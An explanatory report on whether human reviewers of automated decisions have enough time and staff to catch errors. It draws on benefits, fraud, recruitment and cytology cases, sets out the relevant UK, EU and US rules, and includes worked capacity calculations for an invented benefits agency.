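# Human Review of Automated Decisions Under Normal and Peak Workload

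## What human review of an automated decision is

Human review of an automated decision means that a person examines a computer system's decision or recommendation about somebody and can change it. Benefits offices, banks, hospitals and police forces all rely on it. The system may be a machine-learning model or a handful of fixed rules. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates privacy in the EU's own institutions, covers both. Many automated decisions about people are lawful, or acceptable to the public, only because a person reviews them. Whether review works at an organisation's actual volume of cases depends largely on the number of reviewers and the time they have for each case. An organisation may list someone as a reviewer even if they have only eight minutes for a case that needs twelve.

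### From score to reviewer

Usually a score or a rule decides which cases a person sees. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes payment fraud screening with two thresholds. The system approves transactions that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a single threshold for requests for an advance on Universal Credit, a state benefit. A model scores each request before payment, according to DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Staff review the requests that score above the threshold, according to the legal magazine Counsel.

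The selected case then joins a queue, which is sometimes ordered by priority. A reviewer opens the file, sees the person's records next to the system's recommendation, and confirms the recommendation, changes it, or passes the case to someone more senior. In some radiology departments, according to the EDPS, the clinician records a judgement before seeing the system's answer.

A recent British case shows the whole sequence. In 2024 HMRC, the UK tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, began looking for claimants who had moved abroad. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes the process. The Home Office matched claimants against airline passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or longer. In the pilot, experienced staff checked those names against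 payroll tax records and removed the 12% of matches where the person evidently still had a job in the UK. HMRC suspended payment to the others and wrote to ask for evidence of residence. Staff read the replies and either restored the benefit or ended it. Claimants who disagreed could ask for a reconsideration and then appeal.

### Before the decision takes effect, or after a complaint

HMRC's pilot included two reviews. The first was a payroll check before anyone lost money. The second was a reading of evidence after the suspension, which happened only if the claimant wrote back, and people who did not reply lost the benefit.

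In August 2025 HMRC extended the exercise and moved the payroll check to the end, because the experienced staff it had planned to use were unavailable and it judged the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. New enquiries ran at 200 to 400 a week at first and at 1,400 to 5,200 a week from mid-September. By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Its chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that in roughly 14,400 of about 23,700 cases closed by late July 2026, the claimant had been eligible all along. HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check after complaints started, and by mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments that a check before suspension might have spared from interruption.

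So the order matters a good deal, even when the same organisation does the same checks. If review comes first, a slow reviewer mostly holds up the organisation. If it comes afterwards, the claimant suffers from the delay, and someone who never complains may get no review at all. Organisations that make very many decisions sometimes review only a sample afterwards. The EDPS accepts this as practical but points out that the harm may already have happened and that errors outside the sample can go unnoticed.

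HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment. Staff did take that step, but it is less clear that it amounted to review, because moving the payroll check had removed the main evidence that could have changed the outcome at that point. For such arrangements, the EDPS advises presuming automation wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendation, and providing effective oversight accordingly.

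### Every case, or only the flagged ones

Universal Credit claimants send their case managers about two million messages a month. A model flags messages that may indicate a risk of harm so that staff can answer them sooner, according to DWP's official record, *Urgent Journal Messages*. Case managers still read every message, as PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports. The flag changes the order of work, so a message that the model misses waits longer but still reaches a person.

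When people review only flagged cases, nobody sees the errors in cases below the threshold. Deng proposes auditing a random share of the cases that the system settles alone, which adds work for the same analysts. In Deng's test on one public fraud dataset, with simulated audits, the system settled 84.4% of events by itself and left 15.6% to people. The audits raised the share that people had to review to 24.1% of all events. The number of flagged cases therefore underestimates the workload if the organisation also wants to know what its system misses.

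### Where the harm lies

A proposed benefit suspension and a money-laundering alert can sit in very similar queues. The suspension may itself harm someone, and the reviewer's role is to protect that person from it. If the system proposed fewer suspensions, fewer people would need protecting. A money-laundering alert is a sign of possible harm elsewhere, and any such harm would continue even if the system issued no alert.

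Block, the payments company that runs Cash App, had an alert queue of this sort. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025), Block's backlog of unprocessed alerts grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, partly because the company had not foreseen how its growing customer base would affect alert volumes and staffing. Meanwhile, potentially illicit activity continued on its platforms. Generating fewer alerts would have shortened the queue without reducing that activity. The department also faulted Block for generating no alert on a Bitcoin transaction unless the recipient's wallet had more than 1% exposure to terrorism-connected wallets, a threshold for which Block had no risk analysis.

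This distinction matters most when an organisation has to choose between adding approval steps and reducing the number of cases. A reduction can protect people in a queue of suspensions but hide harm in a queue of alerts. Many cases are mixed, such as HMRC's travel match, which began as an alert about public money and became an adverse decision about a parent on suspension.

A case's default outcome is what happens if nobody reviews it in time. The decision takes effect, the case is dropped, or it waits. Waiting can be harmful. In the period that the department examined, from February 2021 to September 2022, an average of 129 days passed between an alert at Block and the report to the authorities. An organisation can change the default. In HMRC's first rollout, a claimant whose evidence nobody had read stayed without payment. Since March 2026, HMRC has given claimants a month to prove that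 they are eligible before it suspends payments.

### Catching errors and overriding the system

A hypothetical benefits agency has ten reviewers. Its automated system proposes to stop or cut payments, and a reviewer is supposed to examine every proposal before it takes effect. If nobody reviews a proposal by its deadline, it takes effect anyway. On an ordinary day, 240 proposals arrive, and 24 of them are wrong.

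Suppose the reviewers correct 18 of those 24 wrong proposals and also change six that were right. Their catch rate, the share of wrong automated decisions that reviewers correct, is 75%. They have changed 24 of the 240 proposals, so their override rate, the share of all automated decisions that reviewers change, rightly or wrongly, is 10%. Six claimants a day would still lose money by mistake, even though a manager might be reassured that the override rate happens to equal the system's error rate.

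Any log of decisions is enough to calculate the override rate, but calculating the catch rate requires knowing which decisions were wrong. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. An override rate of about 5% is equally consistent with attentive officers reviewing an accurate system and with inattentive officers.

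The worry behind such figures is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Experts show this bias too. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, which the EDPS summarises, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

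Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The EDPS describes these as the means to intervene and override, access to the relevant information, agency, and intentions that suit the role. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, explain self-control as, for example, not being tired or drunk. Put simply, a reviewer needs information, authority and a motive to find mistakes.

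Real schemes have fallen short on each of these. Advisers in Polish job centres could formally override a system that sorted unemployed people into categories, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade it. It also reports that staff on Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, processed debt notices without proper review under targets that rewarded volume. Small details of a form can also affect reviewers' motives. The campaign group Privacy International found that Home Office staff must write an explanation when they reject an immigration algorithm's recommendation, but not when they accept it. The Home Office, quoted by the information regulator ICO, says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. Even if so, the required explanation would make a rejection take longer than an acceptance.

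Time affects at least two of the four items on the list, although it is not listed itself. A reviewer with access to a file needs minutes to read it, and attention declines over a long day.

### Volume and time

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the basic constraint in one line:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each output takes at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available in the period. When V × L exceeds C, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review. In both cases, the chance that a reviewer detects an error falls. Naito writes this chance, in effect the catch rate, as d. If a share p of the outputs is wrong, V × p × (1 − d) errors go undetected.

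The invented agency's ten reviewers each have six hours a day for cases, or 3,600 minutes in total. A competent reviewer needs 12 minutes per case to reach the 75% catch rate the agency has set. This required time per case gives the agency a reviewer capacity of 300 cases a day. In a peak week, 450 cases arrive each day.

On an ordinary day, reviewing 240 decisions at 12 minutes each takes 2,880 minutes, which is within the 3,600 the agency has. On a peak day, reviewing 450 decisions takes 5,400 minutes, 50% more than the agency has.

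This would not show up in the monthly figures. Three ordinary weeks and one peak week average 292.5 cases a day, or 3,510 minutes of review, so the agency appears to meet the constraint narrowly. During the peak week itself, reviewers who try to keep up have eight minutes per case. Even if they somehow still caught 75% of wrong proposals, the number they miss would rise from 6 a day to about 11 because more arrive.

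A peak of less than twice the ordinary volume is mild. Naito notes that patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure. HMRC's new enquiries rose more than tenfold in two months. Small workloads can also leave little time for each case. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many still tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

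The inequality is hard to dispute as arithmetic, but L is hard to set because the minutes a case needs depend on how many errors the organisation wants to catch. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe the same limit in software development, where people must approve code that AI agents write. They also make a stronger claim, that once the workload passes some multiple of what reviewers can verify, understanding suddenly stops playing any part in approval. Their examples are schematic and they measure nothing, so the sudden drop remains a conjecture. They are more convincing when they point out that an approval leaves the same log entry whether the reviewer inspected the code or only glanced at passing automated tests.

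Naito's broader argument is about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit and AI makes submitting easy. A benefits agency is in a better position because it runs the system that generates its cases for review. When HMRC restarted its exercise in March 2026, it opened 50 new enquiries a week, compared with 5,240 in the busiest week of the previous autumn.

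## What regulators require of review time and staffing

The law on automated decisions lets organisations decide almost entirely for themselves how much reviewer time each case takes (Naito's L). European, British and Californian rules require a person to play a real part in certain decisions, and an EU directive on platform work also requires enough staff for the job. None of these rules sets a review time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. Understaffing can still have legal consequences, because a very superficial review may not count as a review.

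### When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

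Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, quoted in *Humans in the lead* (2026) by the law firm Shoosmiths, require more than "a token gesture" and a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. *Humans in the lead* also lists the factors that weighed against finding the processing "solely" automated in a recent Austrian ruling. They included training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, record keeping and discussion of the outcome with the person concerned. Staff numbers are not on the list, although most of the listed factors take staff time.

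The UK still has separate rules for solely automated decisions, but it now lets organisations make significant ones, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations that make significant decisions this way must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

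Shoosmiths points out that public bodies will have less incentive to involve a person before the decision. An organisation short of reviewers can let the system decide and review a case only when the person affected asks. Its review workload then depends on how many people complain, which may be far fewer than the number wrongly treated.

The information regulator (ICO)'s draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), gives organisations one month to act on such a request, and up to two more if it is complex or the person has made several. These time limits are the only numbers in the draft that bear on workload. They limit how long the claimant waits but don't set a minimum time for the reviewer to spend on the file. If requests rise while staff numbers stay fixed, a deadline may reduce the time reviewers spend on each file.

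The ICO published this draft on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). In August the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year. The ICO had apparently not published it by 13 November, when its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The older guidance stays available until the ICO finalises the new text, which will also inform a statutory code of practice.

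Another chapter of the draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic and limits
- take the relevant data into account

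The list, which is explicitly non-exhaustive, includes neither review time nor caseload. The fifth criterion comes closest, because a reviewer needs time to read a file in order to take it into account.

The draft is stricter about coverage. The reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision about a person before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. An organisation in Britain that reviews only a sample would therefore be making solely automated decisions about everyone outside the sample, although the EDPS accepts sampling as practical for very large volumes.

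### Recruiters with too many applications

The clearest regulatory finding on workload comes from recruitment. Edwin Coe reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers and published its conclusions in 2026. Many of the employers used tools that score candidates on written applications or skills tests. Most of these employers believed the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand.

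*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report, found that employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on candidates' scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

In the ICO's case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but starts with the greens, may review some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections and that these are solely automated decisions. A successful candidate in the same recruitment round may have had a proper human review.

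The employer in this example had rightly given the manager access to the underlying answers, the authority to disagree with the tool and an instruction to look at everyone. The manager still rationed attention according to the scores, so the people who most needed someone to question the system were the least likely to have that happen.

The ICO says employers can either change their processes so that every candidate gets meaningful human involvement, or accept that they are making solely automated decisions and apply the safeguards. It does not say how many applications a manager can handle.

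The finding is also a reason to doubt what organisations report about their own checking, since the employers in the recruitment study would presumably have said they checked. In a government survey cited in the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight.

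The same reasoning applies outside recruitment. Suppose that on a peak day, when 450 proposals arrive, the ten reviewers at the invented benefits agency give 300 of them the full 12 minutes and approve the other 150 at a glance. On the ICO's view, those 150 would be solely automated decisions, even though the same staff handled all 450 under the same written procedure. If the reviewers instead spent eight minutes on every proposal, it would be much less clear whether the decisions were solely automated, because each proposal would have had some review, but less than the agency considers necessary.

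The ICO treats a rejection as automated if it rests on a low score, even when a manager clicks the button. HMRC defended its Child Benefit exercise by saying that staff suspended each payment. That defence also looks weaker by the ICO's standard, although the ICO's finding concerned employers and different tools.

### What guidance adds about caseload and time

The ICO addresses staffing directly in its audit toolkit, which organisations can use to check their own practice. On the toolkit's *Human review* page, the ICO expects organisations to give reviewers "a manageable caseload" and to have enough resources for reviewers to spend appropriate time on their tasks. It does not define "manageable" or "appropriate". If an organisation outsources the review, it should check that the contractor carries it out properly and at the right stage.

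It also suggests a fallback for system failures, such as manual processing, and manual reviews when automated decisions fall below acceptable levels. Both are sensible, but they give reviewers more work when they may already be under strain. An agency that staffs only for ordinary volume would have no spare staff to run the fallback.

In its September 2025 briefing, the EDPS likewise advises organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review", and explains that the amount depends on the task. Judging whether a photograph shows a traffic offence, for example, takes longer than checking whether a system has correctly labelled it as showing a person driving. The briefing cites a 2017 paper on aviation for the claim that time pressure can worsen automation bias. It also mentions excessive workloads among the Polish job-centre advisers whose managers discouraged overrides. The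 EDPS does not present any of this as legal interpretation.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) put out for consultation in March 2025, gives the most practical treatment of workload. It states that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the intervention will be, and that no single review time is ideal because this depends on the context. It warns that daily decision quotas or commercial targets can leave reviewers without enough time or discourage them from taking it. Robodebt's volume targets are a severe example of this problem.

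The draft then lists questions for the organisation: how much time reviewers usually have, whether that suits the kind of decision, how many cases each reviewer assesses in a day, and whether there is a daily minimum. It recommends going through the process several times with reviewers to estimate the time they spend, and finding out how much time they need before the system goes live. The results can go into the data protection impact assessment, where the organisation records the risks of its data processing. The authority published the final guidance in July 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's summary (2025) lists manageable workloads among its requirements.

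This is more useful than a general instruction to provide enough time because it produces checkable figures. But usual times and daily averages can hide a peak, as they do at the invented agency. An organisation could answer every question honestly and still miss the problem unless it also gave figures for its busiest days.

### Duties to provide reviewers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and in decisions on public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it names automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention review time or staffing levels, though one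 could argue that "support" includes both.

Article 14's only numerical requirement is that at least two qualified people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before an organisation acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The rule does not specify how long they must spend reviewing the match.

Under the Act as adopted, most of the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for uses such as hiring and benefits until December 2027 at the latest.

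The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, is more direct about staffing. It protects people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. Under Article 10, platforms must have "sufficient human resources" to oversee and evaluate the effects of individual decisions that their automated systems make or support. These staff must have the authority to override the system, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for using it. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

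A platform with one trained and fully empowered reviewer for a whole country could meet a requirement for competence and authority, but it would have more trouble showing that it had sufficient human resources. National authorities and courts still have to work out how many reviewers would be enough.

American rules have focused on who reviews decisions. A California law in force since January 2025 bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional who is competent in the clinical issues of the case must make that decision. The law does not set a minimum time for reading the patient's file.

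California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement more generally, in rules whose duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. As in the ICO's draft, a reviewer can do this analysis only with enough time, but California's rules do not specify how much.

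### Whether the law should give a number

The main argument against a legal minimum review time is that cases differ, as the EDPS's photographs show. The Dutch authority adds that a decision with milder consequences may need less time. Even within one benefits agency, a mistyped date may be obvious at once, while a dispute over who lives in a household can take much longer. A minimum could also become the usual time allowed for difficult cases, and a reviewer could meet it by leaving a file open on the screen. Numerical limits are easier to defend for more uniform work, such as screening cell samples for cancer, where US rules cap the daily workload.

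A duty to provide "sufficient" time is hard to enforce. A regulator has to show that reviewers had too little time for the particular cases they handled, and an organisation that has never measured how much time its reviewers need has no figure the regulator could use against it. Hasty approvals may not show up in the decision log either, a problem that Romanchuk and Bondar describe.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine so far under Article 22, for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The French regulator's announcement, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), says the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". The case therefore did not raise the harder question of how much review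 is enough, as it would have if Uber had employed a few people to approve each deactivation within seconds.

Regulators could make an enforceable rule without setting one review time for every organisation. They could require each organisation to set its own required time per case, explain its choice, and report that time alongside the number of cases arriving and reviewers present on its busiest days. An inspector at the invented agency could then compare the 12 minutes required per case with the eight available, without deciding how long benefit cases should take in general.

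The agency could declare that eight minutes is enough, so the inspector would also have to ask for evidence that reviewers working at that speed still correct 75% of the wrong proposals.

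## How much time a case needs and how many reviewers that takes

The invented agency requires 12 minutes per case. If a manager got that figure by dividing the working day by the usual number of cases, it reflects current staffing rather than the time a case needs. To find out how long a case needs, the agency has to time competent reviewers on cases whose right answers it already knows, and count how many wrong automated decisions they catch at different speeds.

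### Timing reviewers on cases with known answers

The agency could test reviewers on old proposals that senior staff have since settled with all the evidence. It would give reviewers a mix of right and wrong proposals and set the time limit for each file at random to 4, 8, 12 or 16 minutes, so that the harder files don't all get more time. The test needs many wrong proposals to measure the catch rate precisely. At the usual error rate, 200 files contain only 20 wrong proposals, and a measured catch rate of 75% could be off by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. With 100 wrong proposals, the margin falls to 8 or 9 points.

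Timing each step also helps. Suppose reviewers take one minute to open a file, four to read it, three to check the claimant's details against other records, two to decide and two to record the decision. They can catch an error only in the nine minutes they spend reading, checking and deciding. Opening and recording take about as long on a busy day as on a quiet one, so when reviewers have less time per case, nearly all of the cut falls on reading and checking.

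Laboratories that screen cervical samples for cancer have often timed how long reviewers spend on each case. In many laboratories, a computer first picks out the parts of a Pap test slide most likely to show abnormal cells, and a cytologist (in older American usage, a cytotechnologist) then decides whether the slide is normal or needs a closer look. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, timed 1,500 cases at a large commercial laboratory in Texas, once with a microscope-based imaging system and once with a newer AI system that shows a gallery of cells on a screen. Software recorded the time from opening a case to entering a diagnosis.

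One reading by a pathologist apparently lasted 81,807 seconds, or nearly 23 hours, presumably because someone had left the case open. Murphy and colleagues therefore excluded times more than three standard deviations above the average. For cytologists using the microscope system, this removed 21 readings of 783 seconds or more. But a 13-minute reading could include a coffee break or involve a difficult slide, and the software cannot distinguish the two. An agency that cleans its data this way may exclude the hard cases it most needs to know about. Asking reviewers to mark interruptions would be safer.

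### The catch rate against minutes

Once the agency has catch rates at several speeds, it can draw a curve through them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of people checking AI output, use this one:

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞) × e^(−kr)

Here r is the time spent on review and p(r) is the chance that an error remains afterwards. Without review, that chance is p0. It never falls below p∞, however long the review lasts, because some errors don't show in the material the reviewer has. The reviewer's skill at checking is k, and a reviewer with a higher k catches more errors per minute. The formula assumes that review reduces errors, that each extra minute helps less than the one before, and that some errors may survive any amount of review.

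For a wrong proposal, p0 is 1, because a reviewer who spends no time on it cannot catch the error. Suppose the agency's trial gives a p∞ of 0.1 and a k of 0.15 per minute. At 12 minutes, kr is 1.8 and the formula gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.165, or about 0.25. Reviewers therefore miss about 25% of wrong proposals and catch about 75%, which is the agency's target.

At eight minutes per case, reviewers miss 37% of wrong proposals. On a peak day, when 45 of the 450 proposals are wrong, about 17 claimants would lose money by mistake, compared with 11 if reviewers still caught 75% of the errors. The figure of 17 may be too low, because the calculation assumes reviewers spend all of the normal 12 minutes examining the case. If opening and recording a case still takes three minutes on a peak day, reviewers have five minutes to examine it instead of nine. Fitting the same curve to examination time alone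 gives a miss rate of 43%.

The agency can also run the formula backwards. If m is the largest share of errors it is willing to miss, the required time is:

r = (1/k) × ln[(p0 − p∞) / (m − p∞)]

Raising the target to 80% would take 14.6 minutes per case, and 85% would take 19.3. Reviewers can't reach 90% however long they take, because a tenth of the errors don't show up in the file. More information can help them find those errors. At HMRC, for example, the payroll record would have revealed wrong matches that staff could not have found by looking at a name for longer.

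Bartolucci and Vivo assume this shape and don't fit it to data on reviewers. There is some evidence from a small study that less time means more misses. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, followed three screeners in Indianapolis for eight weeks. The screeners worked at their usual pace for three weeks, as fast as they felt was safe for the next three, and tried to go about 15% faster still in the last two. Their colleagues rescreened every slide.

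Between the first and last phases, the screeners' workload rose from about 88 slides a day to about 118, and their time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to about 8.6%, based on the counts for each screener (the abstract gives 8.3%). The share of abnormal slides they missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0% (from 11 misses to 21), but this could still be chance. High-grade changes, the most serious precancerous ones, were too rare for a useful comparison, with 24 in each phase. In interviews afterwards, the screeners said they had stopped looking outside the areas the computer selected and had become more hesitant to call a cell abnormal. Two had used a timer to keep up the pace.

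Results from a larger group of screeners seem to point the other way. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the AI system from the Texas study. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* reports on 12 cytologists whose median time per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. It found almost no relationship between a cytologist's median time and the share of abnormal slides they caught. The fastest cytologist caught 92.3%, while the slowest caught 98.0% but also called more than a quarter of the normal slides abnormal.

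I think this is weak evidence that time doesn't matter, since the comparison is between different people.

A fast reviewer may be a good one, with a high k. To predict a peak day, an agency needs to know how the same reviewer performs with less time, so it should vary the time each reviewer gets per case, as Elsheikh and colleagues did.

### Why the average case misleads

A required time of 12 minutes is an average, and few real cases need close to 12 minutes. Suppose 180 of the agency's 240 daily proposals are simple and need six minutes each, while the other 60 involve something like a disputed household and need 30 minutes each. The total is 2,880 minutes, or an average of 12 per case.

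Planning around the average does harm if a manager books every file into a 12-minute slot, because reviewers then can't move time from the simple files to the hard ones. If reviewers catch 75% of errors at 6 minutes in simple cases and at 30 minutes in hard ones, the same kind of curve, fitted separately to each group, implies that at 12 minutes they would miss about 12% of the errors in simple cases and 54% in hard ones. If the error rate is the same in both groups, the overall miss rate is 23%. That is slightly better than the agency's target, so the manager would see no problem, even though reviewers were missing more than half of the errors in disputed households.

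The mix of proposals can also change when the volume doesn't. If half of the 240 proposals were hard instead of a quarter, the work would rise from 2,880 minutes to 4,320, but a chart of daily arrivals would look the same.

Review times vary widely even for Pap slides, which are far more uniform than benefit files. In the Texas study, cytologists using the microscope system averaged 133 seconds a case, with a standard deviation of 110. One of the 12 cytologists in the FDA evaluation had a median of 104 seconds, but one case in twenty took more than 644 seconds. An agency should therefore record the spread of its review times as well as the average, preferably by type of case. The spread also affects how long cases wait in a queue.

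### Paid hours and reviewing hours

The other half of the calculation is the time reviewers actually have. Using the length of the working day, or worse, multiplying someone's best hour, can overstate how much they can review. The trial behind the first computer imager for Pap slides reported rates as high as 320 slides a day. Elsheikh and colleagues point out that this figure was the fastest hourly rate scaled up to eight hours, and that nobody screened that many slides in a day. The highest average, 230 a day, came from someone who screened for only four and a half hours a day. According to the FDA (2016), the trials of this imager and a rival device recorded each person's hours and slide totals but not the time spent on each slide, including setting up, finishing and the gaps in between.

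Small tasks add to the time each case needs. At the Indianapolis laboratory, screeners normally checked the paperwork for each slide, which took about a minute on top of five minutes of screening, or about a fifth more. The researchers removed this task during the study, and the screeners said that was why they were faster than usual even in the first phase.

The Texas laboratory later adopted the AI system for routine work. In the timing study, the system had cut cytologists' average time per case by half, from 133 seconds to 65. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* that in routine use, the number of cases per cytologist per day rose by only 27%, from 74.5 to 94.7. At 65 seconds each, 95 cases would take less than two hours.

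Other duties probably explain much of the gap. Four newer cytologists who only screened Pap tests roughly doubled their daily cases, much as the timing study would predict. Four experienced colleagues, who also rechecked slides and screened other kinds of sample, increased theirs by 5% to 17%. But the newer staff may have improved partly through practice, and the experienced staff were already quick. Both studies also had authors employed by Hologic, which makes the system. Still, an organisation that had halved its review team based on the timing study would have had far too few reviewers.

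So far, the invented agency has assumed that each reviewer spends six hours a day on cases. Suppose it logs two weeks of work and finds that 45 minutes of each reviewer's six hours goes on short breaks, questions from colleagues and waiting for the computer. That leaves 5.25 hours each, or 3,150 minutes a day for all ten reviewers instead of 3,600. Reviewer capacity falls from 300 cases a day to 262. On an ordinary day, utilisation (the arriving work divided by capacity) rises from 0.80 to 0.91. With nine reviewers present, the agency would be 45 minutes short of the review time it needs that day.

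A month with one peak week averages 3,510 minutes of review a day, which no longer fits into the reviewers' available time either. On a peak day, reviewers have seven minutes per case instead of eight, and they miss 41% of the wrong proposals, affecting about 19 people a day.

The table shows what different review times would mean for the agency, using the first curve and 5.25 hours per reviewer.

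| Minutes per case | Catch rate | Reviewers needed for 240 cases | Reviewers needed for 450 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 63% | 7 | 12 |
| 12 | 75% | 10 | 18 |
| 16 | 82% | 13 | 23 |
| 20 | 86% | 16 | 29 |

The table counts only reviewers who are at work, so the agency would have to employ more to cover leave and sickness. It also shows why cutting review time appeals to managers. Going from 12 minutes to 8 saves three reviewers on an ordinary day, but it leads to about three more wrongly stopped payments a day, which may not come to light for months.

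Some of those errors create more work later. Bartolucci and Vivo count the time a case takes as the review plus any later correction by the same team. On an ordinary day, the agency's reviewers miss six wrong proposals. If each led to a complaint that took a reviewer 45 minutes to handle, the complaints would use up all 270 minutes the team has to spare. The invented agency has a separate appeals team, so its reviewers keep that time, but those in a smaller office might not.

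Bartolucci and Vivo also warn against treating headcount as capacity when the limit is a few senior people's time. If only three of the agency's ten reviewers are trained to decide the 60 hard cases, they have 945 minutes for 1,800 minutes of work. The agency would need six such reviewers, even though the team as a whole has time left over.

### A legal limit on slides per day

In American cytology, rules that followed a 1988 law on clinical laboratories allow one person to screen at most 100 slides a day, in no less than eight hours. Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart (2008), in *Informatics applied to cytology*, give the hourly limit as 12.5 slides, or 4.8 minutes each. They add that hours spent on other work don't count, and that laboratory software can stop screeners from signing out more cases once they reach the daily limit.

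The limit of 100 applies to everyone, but most people's own limit should be lower. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) explains that the laboratory's technical supervisor sets each screener's maximum based on performance and reassesses it every six months. The FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* says that laboratories should never use the maximum as a performance target and that some supervisors were not setting individual limits.

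Computer imaging made the counting harder. When the FDA approved the first imager in 2003, it allowed 200 slides a day, and five years later it set a limit of 170 for a second device, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. Laboratories counted in different ways, so the FDA introduced a common method. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the areas the computer picked, as one if the screener examines it in full without the computer, and as one and a half if the screener does both. The total may not exceed 100.

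The FDA's method of counting slides is a sensible way to allow for hard cases, but the legal limit looks too high. Elsheikh (2012) noted in a presentation that the workload studies had counted every slide as one. The Indianapolis screeners handled 118 slides a day and examined a fifth of them in full. That comes to only about 83 under the FDA's method, so they were well within the legal limit when their detection fell.

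The method also has the awkward side effect that a screener who skips full examinations gets a lower count and can take on more slides. The Indianapolis screeners had sped up partly by skipping them, and their share of full examinations fell from 25% to 20%.

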